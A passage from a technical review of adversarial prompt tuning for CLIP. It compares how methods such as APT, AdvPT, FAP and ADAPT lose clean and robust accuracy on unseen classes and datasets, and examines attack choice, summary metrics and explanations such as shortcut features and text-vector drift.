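Class-specific context does worse, losing 4.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy on average. This test can include it because the classes are the same as in training. The changed images don't cause all of the loss, since the prompt is already 2.7 points behind on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gap widens to 4.7 points on sketches and 6.4 on renditions. The prompt has a separate set of vectors for each class, or about two million adjustable numbers in total, and only 16,000 training images. It can therefore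 easily pick up details of the photographs that drawings lack.

A method's robust accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to its performance on changed images. The linear layer is the most robust of the four methods on ImageNet, at 12.9%, but on sketches it scores 3 points lower than the shared prompt and 2 points lower than the hand-crafted one.

Chen and colleagues replaced ObjectNet with ImageNet-A and used 16 vectors. Averaged over their four shifted datasets, the hand-crafted prompt has 23.07% clean and 6.88% robust accuracy, APT has 23.28% and 7.65%, and FAP has 22.29% and 7.57%. APT scores lower than the hand-crafted prompt only in clean accuracy on ImageNet-R, by half a point.

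The APT prompt in this test appears to be the one from the cross-dataset test, because its ImageNet scores are identical in both. If so, the same prompt gained 0.2 points of clean accuracy on changed images of familiar classes but lost 1.6 points on datasets with other class names. A good result on changed images therefore can't replace a test with new class names.

AdvPT gives similar results on ordinary CLIP. Zhang and colleagues tuned 32 context vectors on ImageNet and report these clean accuracies, in per cent, for the smaller model (ViT-B/16) and the larger one (ViT-L/14):

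| Dataset | ViT-B/16, hand-crafted | ViT-B/16, AdvPT | ViT-L/14, hand-crafted | ViT-L/14, AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.7 | 46.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.5 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.9 | 45.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

The smaller model loses 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.3 on sketches, but gains more than that on the other two datasets. The larger model doesn't lose accuracy on any of the four. Robust accuracy rises by about 8 points on average with both models. That gain is weaker evidence, because AdvPT's main attack doesn't take the tuned prompt into account.

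### What ImageNet as the source hides

Chen and colleagues used the same type of encoder, the same budget, 16 vectors and 16 shots in both of their main transfer tests. APT's clean accuracy was 12.0 points below the hand-crafted prompt's on new classes and 1.6 points below it on other datasets. These losses are 29% and 5% of the hand-crafted prompt's accuracy, so its lower accuracy in the cross-dataset test does not explain the difference.

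Surprisingly, a prompt tuned on ImageNet can lose less accuracy on a dataset than a prompt tuned on some of that dataset's own classes. A prompt tuned on five classes of satellite images loses 18.9 points on the other five, while one tuned on ImageNet, which has little in common with satellite images, loses 2.6 points across all ten. On flowers, the corresponding losses are 19.3 and 2.5 points.

One likely reason is the number of classes. Context vectors tuned on ImageNet have to work with 1,000 class names, so they are less likely to suit only a few of them. Tuning on ImageNet also uses far more training images, 16,000 compared with 80 for half of EuroSAT.

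The encoder also matters because TeCoA had already trained it on ImageNet with the hand-crafted prompt, which leaves little for prompt tuning on ImageNet to improve. This tuning raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 point, whereas tuning on half of each dataset raised accuracy on the base classes by an average of 14 points. A prompt that barely changes the model's answers on its own training classes will probably not change them much elsewhere.

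Training on many classes doesn't guarantee good transfer. APT trained on 500 ImageNet classes still lost 6.4 points of clean accuracy on the other 500, although the encoder's own training favours the hand-crafted prompt there.

Some of the target datasets also overlap with ImageNet, most clearly the pets dataset. The single-vector prompt gained most on pets, so that result may partly measure performance on familiar classes. The average is worth reporting both with and without such datasets.

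Cross-dataset results from ImageNet therefore poorly predict how much accuracy a prompt will lose on unseen tasks when someone tunes it on a few dozen classes of their own. The base-to-new test is closer to that case, but it keeps the type of image the same. A more direct test would tune the prompt on a small dataset, such as pets or EuroSAT, and evaluate it on the other ten datasets. The cross-dataset tests described above all tune on ImageNet, so they don't measure this loss, though results for small source datasets may exist elsewhere.

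The same tests also cover only classification, and CLIP has other uses:

- **Retrieval.** The model finds the caption that belongs to an image. An experimenter could put the context vectors in front of whole captions and compare the share of correct matches with and without them, attacking each image to lower its similarity to its own caption. The context vectors have only ever preceded short class names, so a full sentence may suit them badly.
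- **Segmentation.** The model assigns a class to each part of an image. The prompt still ends in a class name, so the hand-crafted and tuned versions are easy to swap. The attack has to raise the error over the whole picture, and the score has to count correctly labelled regions or pixels.
- **Visual question answering.** Many systems pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model and don't use CLIP's text encoder at all. A tuned text prompt then has no effect, good or bad. Vectors learned on the image side, as in FAP, would still change the input to the language model and would need a test of their own.

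## Checking the attack and the summary score

APT loses about as much robust accuracy on new classes under stronger attacks as under PGD, so a weak attack doesn't explain the loss. But one common summary score barely reflects it.

### Which prompt the attack uses

An attacker can write the class texts with the model's own prompt or a different one. Li and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using the six prompts mentioned earlier, which range from ordinary sentences to random strings. They gave the model each prompt in turn and, each time, attacked it with each of the six.

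For five of the six prompts, the attack was strongest when it used the same prompt as the model. The exception was "this is a photo of a [class]", where using "a photo of a [class]" made the attack only 0.06 points stronger. Attacking with a different prompt from the model's raised robust accuracy by up to 3.3 points.

A mismatch matters far more with a tuned prompt. Li and colleagues report that an APT prompt trained on all the data has 24.8% robust accuracy when the attack uses that same prompt, but 35.3% to 37.9% when the attack uses any of the other six. Attacking the test images once through the hand-crafted prompt, then reusing them for both prompts, would overstate the tuned prompt's robust accuracy on its training classes by more than 10 points. APT's robust loss on new classes is 5.2 points at the same budget, so an overstatement half as large would hide it.

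The same figures help to rule out gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker although image changes that fool the model still exist. If APT masked its gradients, images attacked through another prompt might fool the model more often than images attacked through its own prompt, but they fooled it less often.

### What AdvPT's attacker does not know

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both encoders completely but not the tuned prompt. Their PGD attack does not use the texts. At 16/255, it left original CLIP with 6% to 50% robust accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. AutoAttack, which uses the texts, left it with 0.0%.

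AdvPT's prompts kept roughly 3% to 30% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this may overstate their protection. The assumption about the attacker suggests that AutoAttack used the hand-crafted texts. If so, the attack was matched to the hand-crafted prompt but not to the tuned one.

*MoAPT* (2025), which proposes a mixture of several learned prompts, includes a fairer comparison. It retrains AdvPT in APT's setting, with a TeCoA encoder, a budget of 4/255 and an attacker who knows the prompt. These are averages over eleven datasets with 16 shots, on the training classes:

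| Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, PGD (%) | Robust, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 33.07 | 10.40 | 9.50 |
| AdvPT | 52.96 | 13.13 | 11.40 |
| APT | 51.06 | 20.26 | 15.67 |

AdvPT's robust gain under PGD is now less than 3 points, compared with 13 to 33 points on the smaller model in its own paper. The encoder and the budget also changed, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain all of the difference. Still, AdvPT's 13.1% is close to the 12.3% that Li and colleagues got from their constant strategy, which also trains on images attacked in advance. AdvPT's original robust figures therefore aren't comparable with APT's.

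*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* found the same pattern more widely. The defences it tested were generally more robust against a black-box attack, in which the attacker can't see inside the model, than against a white-box attack.

### What CW and AutoAttack add to PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the usual training loss. Ignoring the rescaling of vectors to unit length, that gradient with respect to the image's vector is

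$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(w_j-w_y)$$

so the attack pushes the image from the right text $w_y$ towards each wrong text $w_j$, in proportion to that class's probability $p_j$. This can go wrong in two ways:

- If the model is very confident, every $p_j$ in the sum is tiny. With two classes and a similarity gap of 0.10, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005. In low-precision arithmetic, the gradient may round to zero, and PGD then stops moving.
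- If the code leaves out the temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal. The attack then pushes towards the average of the wrong classes instead of the closest rival.

Both faults make a prompt look more robust than it is.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack tries to reduce the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The gradient of this gap doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident, and the temperature doesn't change its direction.

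AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. The second uses the same search but targets particular wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square, randomly alters patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It needs no gradients, so it can expose a model that masks them.

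Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on new classes at 4/255. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent over ten datasets, without ImageNet. ADAPT-M is a version of their method, ADAPT, with learned vectors in both encoders.

| Prompt | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 14.90 | 14.59 | 13.18 |
| APT | 9.83 | 9.45 | 8.56 |
| ADAPT | 14.41 | 13.64 | 12.59 |
| FAP | 14.98 | 13.32 | 12.19 |
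| ADAPT-M | 16.45 | 14.86 | 13.79 |

APT loses 5.1 points under PGD, 5.1 under CW and 4.6 under AutoAttack. Each loss is 34% to 35% of the hand-crafted prompt's robust accuracy.

The PGD column again matches the sum of ten results divided by eleven. If the other columns contain the same error, the true losses are about 5.6, 5.7 and 5.1 points, and the percentages don't change.

FAP is level with the hand-crafted prompt under PGD but about a point behind it under CW and AutoAttack. ADAPT-M's lead over the hand-crafted prompt shrinks from 1.6 points under PGD to 0.3 under CW and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Both methods score about 1.6 points lower under CW than under PGD, while the prompts without image-side vectors drop by less than 0.8. A PGD score alone is therefore not enough to show that a prompt in both encoders matches the hand-crafted one on new classes.

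On the training classes, stronger attacks reduce APT's advantage without removing it. Li and colleagues report that, with all the training data, APT's robust accuracy exceeds the hand-crafted prompt's by 14.4 points under PGD, 12.2 under CW and 11.1 under AutoAttack. They also tested the same APT prompt with TPGD, an attack taken from an earlier defence called TRADES. The prompt's robust accuracy was 39.4% under TPGD but 19.7% under AutoAttack, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

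A defence with unusual components also needs to be tested with an attack designed around them. ADAPT trains extra "decoy" prompts to absorb misleading patterns, and Chen and colleagues built an attack that uses these decoys to pick the three most promising wrong classes. It cut ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 13.66%, a relative fall of 13%. AutoAttack, which doesn't use the decoys, also cut it by 13%, so using them seems to have helped the attacker little. Prompts that change with each input at test time are harder to attack properly because the attack has to account for those changes.

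### A quick check on published scores

A model's robust accuracy should be no higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, apart from small differences due to chance or to the choice of test images. In two results in *MoAPT*, it is much higher under AutoAttack.

On DTD, the hand-crafted prompt scores 11.17% under PGD and 20.51% under AutoAttack. The 20.51% may be a typo for 10.51%. With that correction, the average under AutoAttack would fall from 9.50% to 8.59%, very close to the 8.55% that Li and colleagues report.

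The other case affects a comparison between methods. APT trained on all the data scores 24.51% on EuroSAT under PGD and 29.79% under AutoAttack. If the first figure should be 34.51%, APT's average would rise from 23.69% to 24.60%, again close to Li and colleagues' result of 24.76%. The new method's lead over APT would be about 1.2 points instead of 2.2.

### How the harmonic mean hides a loss

A base-to-new test gives four scores: clean and robust accuracy on the base classes ($C_b$, $R_b$) and on the new ones ($C_n$, $R_n$). Chen and colleagues combine them into a harmonic mean:

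$$H=\frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{C_b}+\dfrac{1}{R_b}+\dfrac{1}{C_n}+\dfrac{1}{R_n}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low, so a method can't make up for very poor robustness with high clean accuracy. For the hand-crafted prompt at 4/255, it is

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{44.51}+\frac{1}{14.62}+\frac{1}{42.16}+\frac{1}{16.14}}=22.66$$

and for APT

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{58.62}+\frac{1}{27.40}+\frac{1}{30.13}+\frac{1}{10.96}}=22.47$$

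The two results differ by only 0.2, even though APT raised clean accuracy by 14 points and robust accuracy by 13 on the base classes, and lowered them by 12 and 5 on the new classes.

The formula also weights the four scores unevenly. For APT, one more point of robust accuracy on new classes would raise $H$ by about 1.05, while one more point of clean accuracy on new classes would raise it by 0.14. The larger of APT's two losses, the one in clean accuracy, therefore affects $H$ fairly little.

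With a larger image encoder, ViT-L/14, anyone using the harmonic mean to judge transfer would choose the wrong prompt. The mean rises from 43.51 for the hand-crafted prompt to 48.18 for APT, even though APT is less accurate on the new classes.

Small changes to the recipe alter the verdict:

| How the scores are combined | Hand-crafted | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of the four averages | 22.66 | 22.47 |
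| Ordinary mean of the four averages | 29.36 | 31.78 |
| Harmonic mean for each dataset, then averaged | 21.39 | 19.88 |
| Harmonic mean of six scores, ten datasets | 17.86 | 14.33 |

The last row comes from the paper's comparison of attacks. It adds the CW and AutoAttack scores on new classes, so three of the six scores measure robust accuracy on new classes. With only the four usual scores on the same ten datasets, the results would be 20.9 and 20.4.

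Some papers report a harmonic mean of only two scores, clean and robust accuracy on the same task, which has the same weakness. In the cross-dataset test by Chen and colleagues, APT raises this mean from 16.33 to 17.06 while losing 1.6 points of clean accuracy. None of these summary scores can replace the two transfer losses, each of which can be computed with one subtraction.

### Averages, seeds and chance

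An average gives every dataset equal weight, even those such as aircraft, where the hand-crafted prompt's accuracy is too low to fall much. EuroSAT, which has five new classes, accounts for 30% of APT's average robust loss at 4/255, and EuroSAT and Caltech101 together account for just over half. Without EuroSAT, the average loss falls from 5.2 to 4.0 points, and the median over all eleven datasets is 3.9. APT still loses on nine of the eleven, so the loss is real, but its size depends heavily on which datasets are included.

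**Random seeds.** The hand-crafted prompt isn't trained, so only the tuned prompt's accuracy varies between training runs. If its average accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as estimated earlier for FAP, three runs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points around the measured loss, and five runs give about ±1.9. Three runs are enough to establish a 12-point loss but not to distinguish a one-point loss from none. Redrawing the training images for each run also helps. Li and colleagues drew theirs once and used the same images for every method, which is fair to the methods but leaves the results dependent on one draw.

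A prompt that gives the same answer for every image is useless, but it still scores about 20% (chance) on EuroSAT's five new classes. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also about 20%, far above APT's 5.3% and only slightly below the hand-crafted prompt's 22.4%. When a prompt's clean and robust accuracy are nearly equal and both near chance, it may be failing in this way.

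### A comparison without the hand-crafted prompt

A method can beat another tuned prompt on unseen tasks and still lose badly to the hand-crafted one. *MoAPT* includes the kind of test that ImageNet-based results leave out: it tunes prompts on a small dataset, Caltech101, and tests them on nine others. It reports that its mixture of prompts generalises better than APT, but the comparison has no row for the hand-crafted prompt. That row can be worked out from the paper's separate results for each dataset:

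| Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 27.4 | 6.7 |
| APT, tuned on Caltech101 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| Mixture, tuned on Caltech101 | 18.4 | 4.9 |

APT loses 12.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of robust accuracy, roughly half of what the hand-crafted prompt had. The mixture loses 9.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Both clean losses are far larger than the 1.6 points that Chen and colleagues found for an APT prompt tuned on ImageNet. The small losses in the usual cross-dataset test therefore seem to depend on using ImageNet as the source. The exact size of the loss may not carry over, because this is one experiment with one small source dataset and the prompts were trained on all of its images.

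### Choosing among all the classes

In the base-to-new test, the model never chooses between a base name and a new one, but a deployed system usually has one list with all the names. With a tuned prompt, the model might tell two kinds of unseen flower apart yet mistake both for a flower used in training, and the usual test wouldn't detect that error.

*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for prompts tuned on clean images. It shows that for any model, one can construct another that has the same harmonic mean but confuses base and new classes more often.

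One remedy is to measure accuracy over all the names at once, as was done for DeCoOp, an earlier prompt-tuning method, but the result depends on the mix of test images. Suppose that, with all the names available, a prompt correctly classifies 70% of base images and 30% of new ones. Its overall accuracy is 50% if the two groups are equally large, 63% if there are five times as many base images as new ones, and 37% if there are five times as many new images as base ones.

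The score that Hua and colleagues propose, also called OpenworldAUC, avoids this by comparing pairs. It takes one base image $x_b$ and one new image $x_n$ and counts the pair as a success only if three things hold:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[g(x_b)=y_b]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r(x_b)>r(x_n)]\cdot\mathbf{1}[h(x_n)=y_n]\Big]$$

A pair of one base image and one new image counts toward the summary score only if the model classifies the base image correctly among the base names ($g$), classifies the new image correctly among the new names ($h$), and gives the base image a higher score $r$ for belonging to the base classes than it gives the new image. For most methods, Hua and colleagues use the highest probability among the base classes as $r$. If the three conditions held independently for 80%, 70% and 90% of pairs, the summary score would be about 50%, so values well below ordinary accuracies are normal.

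Hand-crafted prompts average 47.83 and CoOp 47.59 over eleven datasets and five seeds, but the two differ widely on individual datasets. CoOp scores 11 points higher on flowers and 14 higher on EuroSAT, but 8 lower on both cars and food. OpenworldAUC accounts for confusion between base and new classes, but gains on base classes can still cancel losses on new ones, so it doesn't measure transfer loss.

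The paper's own method has the best average, 60.94. It uses separate prompts to recognise base images and to classify them, and keeps a hand-crafted prompt for the new classes because a learned one could overfit the base classes.

These tests use no attacked images, and the adversarial base-to-new results discussed above all keep the base and new class names in separate lists. An experimenter could test robustness on the full list by giving it to both the model and the attack, then reporting accuracy on the new images separately. Robust accuracy could only fall or stay the same, because the attacker could aim for more wrong answers.

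### What a report of transfer loss must state

- The image encoder, how its developers trained it, and the perturbation budget they used.
- The exact wording of the hand-crafted prompt, and its scores with that encoder.
- The classes, shots, context length and number of epochs used for tuning, and the number of random seeds.
- Clean and robust transfer loss as two separate figures, for each dataset as well as on average.
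- The attack's name, budget, number of steps and step size, and which prompt it used.
- AutoAttack results for both the tuned and the hand-crafted prompt.
- Accuracy on the training classes, to show that training worked.
- The accuracy of random guessing on each unseen task.
- Whether the model chose among the new names only or among all of them.

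## Finding out why the tuned prompt fails on unseen classes

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, features that resist attack only on the classes used for training. Their published accuracies suggest a simpler problem: most of APT's drop in robust accuracy on new classes comes from images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Experiments with clean images suggest two causes that don't depend on an attack. Tuning moves the text vectors away from positions that matched CLIP's image vectors, and a short list of class names does little to prevent this.

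### Plotting the loss during training

The accuracy of a finished prompt doesn't show how it went wrong, but its losses during training can narrow down the cause:

1. Save the context vectors every few epochs.
2. For each saved prompt, compute the loss on unaltered test images of the base classes and of the new classes, each with its own list of names.
3. Attack both sets of images afresh through that saved prompt and compute the loss again.
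4. Add the hand-crafted prompt's four losses as horizontal lines for comparison.

| What the curves do | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The loss on training images stops falling almost at once | Training failed |
| Robust loss falls on training images but rises on fresh images of the same classes | Robust overfitting |
| Clean and robust loss rise together on new classes | The prompt no longer suits the new class names |
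| Robust loss on new classes rises faster than clean loss | Protection against attack doesn't carry over |

In the Caltech101 run described earlier, robust loss rose only on the new classes and diverged from clean loss, which fits the last row. Chen and colleagues also varied APT's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and its training length from 50 to 200 epochs. The gap in robust loss between base and new classes varied in size but appeared across these settings, so a poor choice of one setting can't explain it.

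Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an attacked image's cosine similarity is 0.01 higher with the wrong text than with the right one. With two classes and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 1.3. If the difference grows to 0.04, the loss rises to about 4.0, but accuracy doesn't change because the image was already misclassified. Accuracy is therefore worth plotting next to loss.

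The gap between robust and clean loss can also widen without the prompt relying on shortcuts. When an attack shifts the image's vector by $\Delta r$, the score of class $y$ relative to class $j$ changes by $(w_y-w_j)^\top\Delta r/\tau$. If tuning pushes the text vectors of the new classes further apart, the same shift has a larger effect on the loss. The obvious control is to plot the same curves for a prompt tuned on clean images with the same encoder.

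### Why this is not ordinary robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described a similar-looking problem that affects the training classes. Most networks trained on clean images can keep training for a long time without getting worse on new images, but adversarially trained networks often can't. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

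Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves but didn't remove the problem, and neither did changing the network's size. Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. Rice and colleagues found only one method that could beat it, training with extra unlabelled images, but its results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

Early stopping normally relies on held-out images of the training classes. In the Caltech101 run, the loss on those classes held steady while the prompt got worse on new classes, so this check would not have stopped training. The check has to use classes that the prompt never trained on. An experimenter can set aside a few base classes for this, but must not use the new classes from the final test, because choosing the best epoch on them would inflate the test accuracy.

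### The shortcut account

According to Chen and colleagues, a prompt can lower its training loss by learning the patterns that the attack produces on the base classes, which they call "pseudo-robust features". The prompt then resists attacks on the base classes, but the patterns don't help with other classes.

An artificial task illustrates this. The task is to tell birds from non-birds using two features. The first is a "semantic" feature that keeps its meaning throughout, and the second is a shortcut that changes sign in the new data. In the base data, birds cluster around (1.5, 3) and non-birds around (−1.5, −3). In the new data, birds cluster around (1.5, −3) and non-birds around (−1.5, 3).

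A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "bird". With weights of 1.5 and 3, a typical base bird scores

$$1.5\times1.5+3\times3=11.25$$

and a typical new bird scores

$$1.5\times1.5+3\times(-3)=-6.75$$

which is wrong.

The example also shows why training on attacks could make matters worse. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the score of this classifier can fall by up to 4.5ε, so a typical base bird withstands any attack smaller than 11.25/4.5 = 2.5. The same calculation for other weights gives:

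| Weights (semantic, shortcut) | Score of a base bird | Attack that a base bird withstands | Score of a new bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, 3 | 11.25 | 2.5 | −6.75 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Of the three classifiers, the one that is most robust on the base data does not use the semantic feature. In the simulation, standard adversarial tuning relied heavily on the shortcut, and its robust accuracy on the new data was 0%.

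However, the example builds in the reversal it is meant to explain. If the shortcut were uninformative in the new data rather than reversed, a typical new bird would lie at (1.5, 0). The classifier with weights of 1.5 and 3 would still classify it correctly, with a score of 2.25, but an attack of 0.5 would be enough to change the answer. Accuracy falls below chance only if the shortcut reverses. APT's 12% accuracy on the five new EuroSAT classes, where guessing would score 20%, looks like a reversal, but the results on most of the other datasets are less extreme.

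The example also applies the same two weights to the new data, whereas a CLIP prompt produces a new text vector for each new class name. A shortcut in the prompt therefore carries over to unseen classes only if it persists when the prompt is combined with a different name. The example can't show whether this happens, so it has to be tested experimentally.

ADAPT's decoy prompts offer some support from a real model. Chen and colleagues trained them to classify attacked images of the base classes while keeping their text vectors away from those of the hand-crafted prompts. The decoys did well on the base classes and much worse on the new ones, which shows that such prompts exist but not that an ordinary APT prompt is one of them. Because training pushed the decoys away from the hand-crafted text, the experiment also can't separate the effect of shortcuts from the effect of distance.

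### What the theorem adds

Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which a tuned prompt classifies new classes correctly. They split each image vector into two perpendicular parts, $z=s+u$, where $s$ carries the meaning and $u$ the shortcut. All image vectors and text vectors have length 1. The condition is

$$\gamma>2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_U$$

with these terms:

- $\gamma$ is the margin. Using only the part $s$, the hand-crafted text of the right class must beat every other hand-crafted text by at least this much. The proof assumes that this holds for all but a share $\zeta$ of new-class images.
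- $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a class's tuned text vector and its hand-crafted one.
- $B$ is the greatest length that the shortcut part $u$ can have.
- $\varepsilon_U$ is the length of the largest shortcut part in any tuned text vector.

The two epsilons have nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

The proof compares the score of the right class with that of any rival. On the semantic part, the hand-crafted texts give the right class a lead of at least $\gamma$. Tuning moves each of the two text vectors by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$, so it can reduce that lead by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$. On the shortcut part, each text vector can contribute at most $B\varepsilon_U$ in the wrong direction, so the two together can contribute at most $2B\varepsilon_U$. If $\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\varepsilon_U$, the right class still wins,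 whatever the shortcut part of the image is. The error rate on new classes is then at most $\zeta$.

The theorem assumes that the hand-crafted text vectors have no shortcut part. Any shortcut part in a tuned vector therefore comes from how it differs from the hand-crafted one, so $\varepsilon_U$ can't exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$. Staying close to the hand-crafted prompt limits both terms.

In fact, the second term is unnecessary. Write $h_c$ for the hand-crafted vector of class $c$ and $\Delta_c$ for the change that tuning makes to it. The right class $y$ then leads a rival $c$ by

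$$z^\top(h_y-h_c)+z^\top(\Delta_y-\Delta_c)\;\ge\;\gamma-2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$$

The first product is at least $\gamma$ because the hand-crafted vectors are perpendicular to $u$, and the second is at least $-2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ because $z$ has length 1. A margin above $2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is therefore enough by itself. The theorem supports keeping the text vectors near the hand-crafted ones but provides no separate reason to remove shortcuts. This is consistent with ADAPT's ablations, where dropping the closeness term lowers accuracy on new classes more than dropping the decoys does.

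The paper doesn't measure $\gamma$, and the condition is probably too strict for real prompts. In the dog example from the start, the right text led by 0.04. The condition would then require every text vector to move by less than 0.02, so the cosine similarity between each tuned vector and its hand-crafted counterpart would have to exceed 0.9998.

The guaranteed error rate isn't low either. The hand-crafted prompt correctly classifies every image that meets the margin condition, so $\zeta$ is at least that prompt's error rate. At 4/255, the hand-crafted prompt misclassifies an average of 58% of clean images from the new classes. So at best, the theorem guarantees that a prompt very close to the hand-crafted one does about as well.

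### A test on images of textures

To connect the theorem with real CLIP vectors, Chen and colleagues learned a 512 × 512 matrix by adversarial training on the base classes of DTD, keeping the encoders and the hand-crafted prompt fixed. Multiplying an image's vector by this matrix gives a "learned component", and subtracting that component from the vector leaves a remainder. They classified each part separately with the hand-crafted prompt. The last row of the table, for the whole vector, comes from their main test at 4/255.

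| Part of the image vector | Base, clean/robust (%) | New, clean/robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | 37.27/15.74 | 22.45/10.65 |
| Remainder | 19.93/9.78 | 30.56/14.98 |
| Whole vector | 32.87/16.09 | 34.30/18.48 |

The learned component does better than the remainder on the base classes but worse on the new ones. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain information that helps with some classes more than others, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

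The whole-vector row makes it less likely that adversarial training learned shortcuts that resist attack. If the two tests used the same budget, the learned component raises clean accuracy on the base classes by 4.4 points but does not raise robust accuracy.

The experiment also tests the image vectors rather than a learned prompt. Its matrix has 262,144 adjustable numbers, 32 times as many as a prompt with 16 shared vectors, so it can easily overfit in ways that a prompt can't. Learning a second matrix on clean images would show whether the split is related to attacks.

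### Drift from the original text vectors

A simpler explanation is that tuning moves the text vectors too far from where CLIP's original training put them. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) compared CoOp prompts with hand-crafted ones on eleven datasets, using only clean images. Prompts whose text vectors were further from the hand-crafted ones lost a larger share of new-class accuracy. DTD had both the greatest distance and the greatest relative loss, 20.6%.

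A correlation over eleven datasets could have other causes, such as some datasets simply being harder. But Yao and colleagues also reduced the distance directly, by adding the squared distance to the training loss:

| Prompt | Base classes (%) | New classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| CoOp | 82.63 | 67.99 |
| CoOp with the distance penalty (KgCoOp) | 80.73 | 73.6 |

The penalty recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost on new classes. Any strong enough penalty would do that, since it eventually turns the tuned prompt into the hand-crafted one. But the prompt also kept 86% of its gain on the base classes, which is more informative because it means that most of the change to the prompt that hurt new classes wasn't needed for the base classes.

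CoOp loses 6.2 points here, compared with the 11.0 that Zhou and colleagues measured with the same type of encoder. Yao and colleagues retrained CoOp and averaged three seeds, so the size of the drop depends noticeably on the training run or its settings.

Distance alone doesn't show what goes wrong. Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*, looked at how the text vectors relate to each other. For every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, they computed

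$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,w_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(w_i,w_k)/\tau)}$$

which is the share of class $i$'s similarity that goes to class $j$. In a prompt tuned on half of EuroSAT, "River" came out closer to "Forest" than to "Sea or Lake", and "Sea or Lake" was unusually close to "Highway or Road". The hand-crafted prompt kept the more sensible relations. With the tuned prompt, the model's scores for images of rivers and of seas or lakes also overlapped heavily.

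This check needs no images or attack, so it is easy to run on an adversarially tuned prompt. However, the low temperature exaggerates differences. At $\tau=0.01$, a cosine higher by 0.02 makes $P_{ij}$ about seven times as large, so the raw cosines are worth printing too.

Jung and Lee added a term that keeps the tuned prompt's relations $P_{ij}$ close to the hand-crafted prompt's. Averaged over eleven datasets, the term raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 66.61% to 71.91% and left base accuracy almost unchanged. Averaging several hand-crafted templates and sampling classes at random raised new-class accuracy further, to 73.75%. The term also covers 200 additional class names per dataset, generated by ChatGPT-4o, so the gain could come from preserving the relations, training with more names, or both.

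### Too few classes

The small number of training classes is a likely reason the text vectors drift, as suggested earlier. *Prompt Pre-Training with Twenty-Thousand Classes for Open-Vocabulary Visual Recognition* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from clean tuning. A prompt tuned on DTD's 47 textures scored 33.4% on the flowers dataset, where a hand-crafted prompt scored 61.8%.

A prompt tuned on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with more than 20,000 classes, averaged 67.0% accuracy on ten other datasets, 3.1 points above CoOp. On ImageNet-21K itself, it scored 25.3%. A CoOp prompt tuned on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 20.8% there, a point below the hand-crafted prompt.

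These results fit the pattern in the adversarial tests, where APT lost far less accuracy when its prompt was tuned on all of ImageNet than when it was tuned on half of a small dataset. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of classes. With 16 images per class, twenty times as many classes also means twenty times as many images, and Ren and colleagues also changed the training loss.

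### Training on attacked images alone

Some runs do badly on new classes because they never learned the base classes, as in the failed DTD run mentioned earlier. That run used eight shots and a loss computed only on attacked images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* suggests that the model was too inaccurate on clean images from the small training sample to learn anything from attacked ones.

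Tuning on clean images first worked, which supports this. A two-term loss like FAP's also worked on the same sample, without a separate clean-image stage.

The paper's results for different numbers of shots show which designs are at risk. These are clean accuracies on DTD in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Method | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
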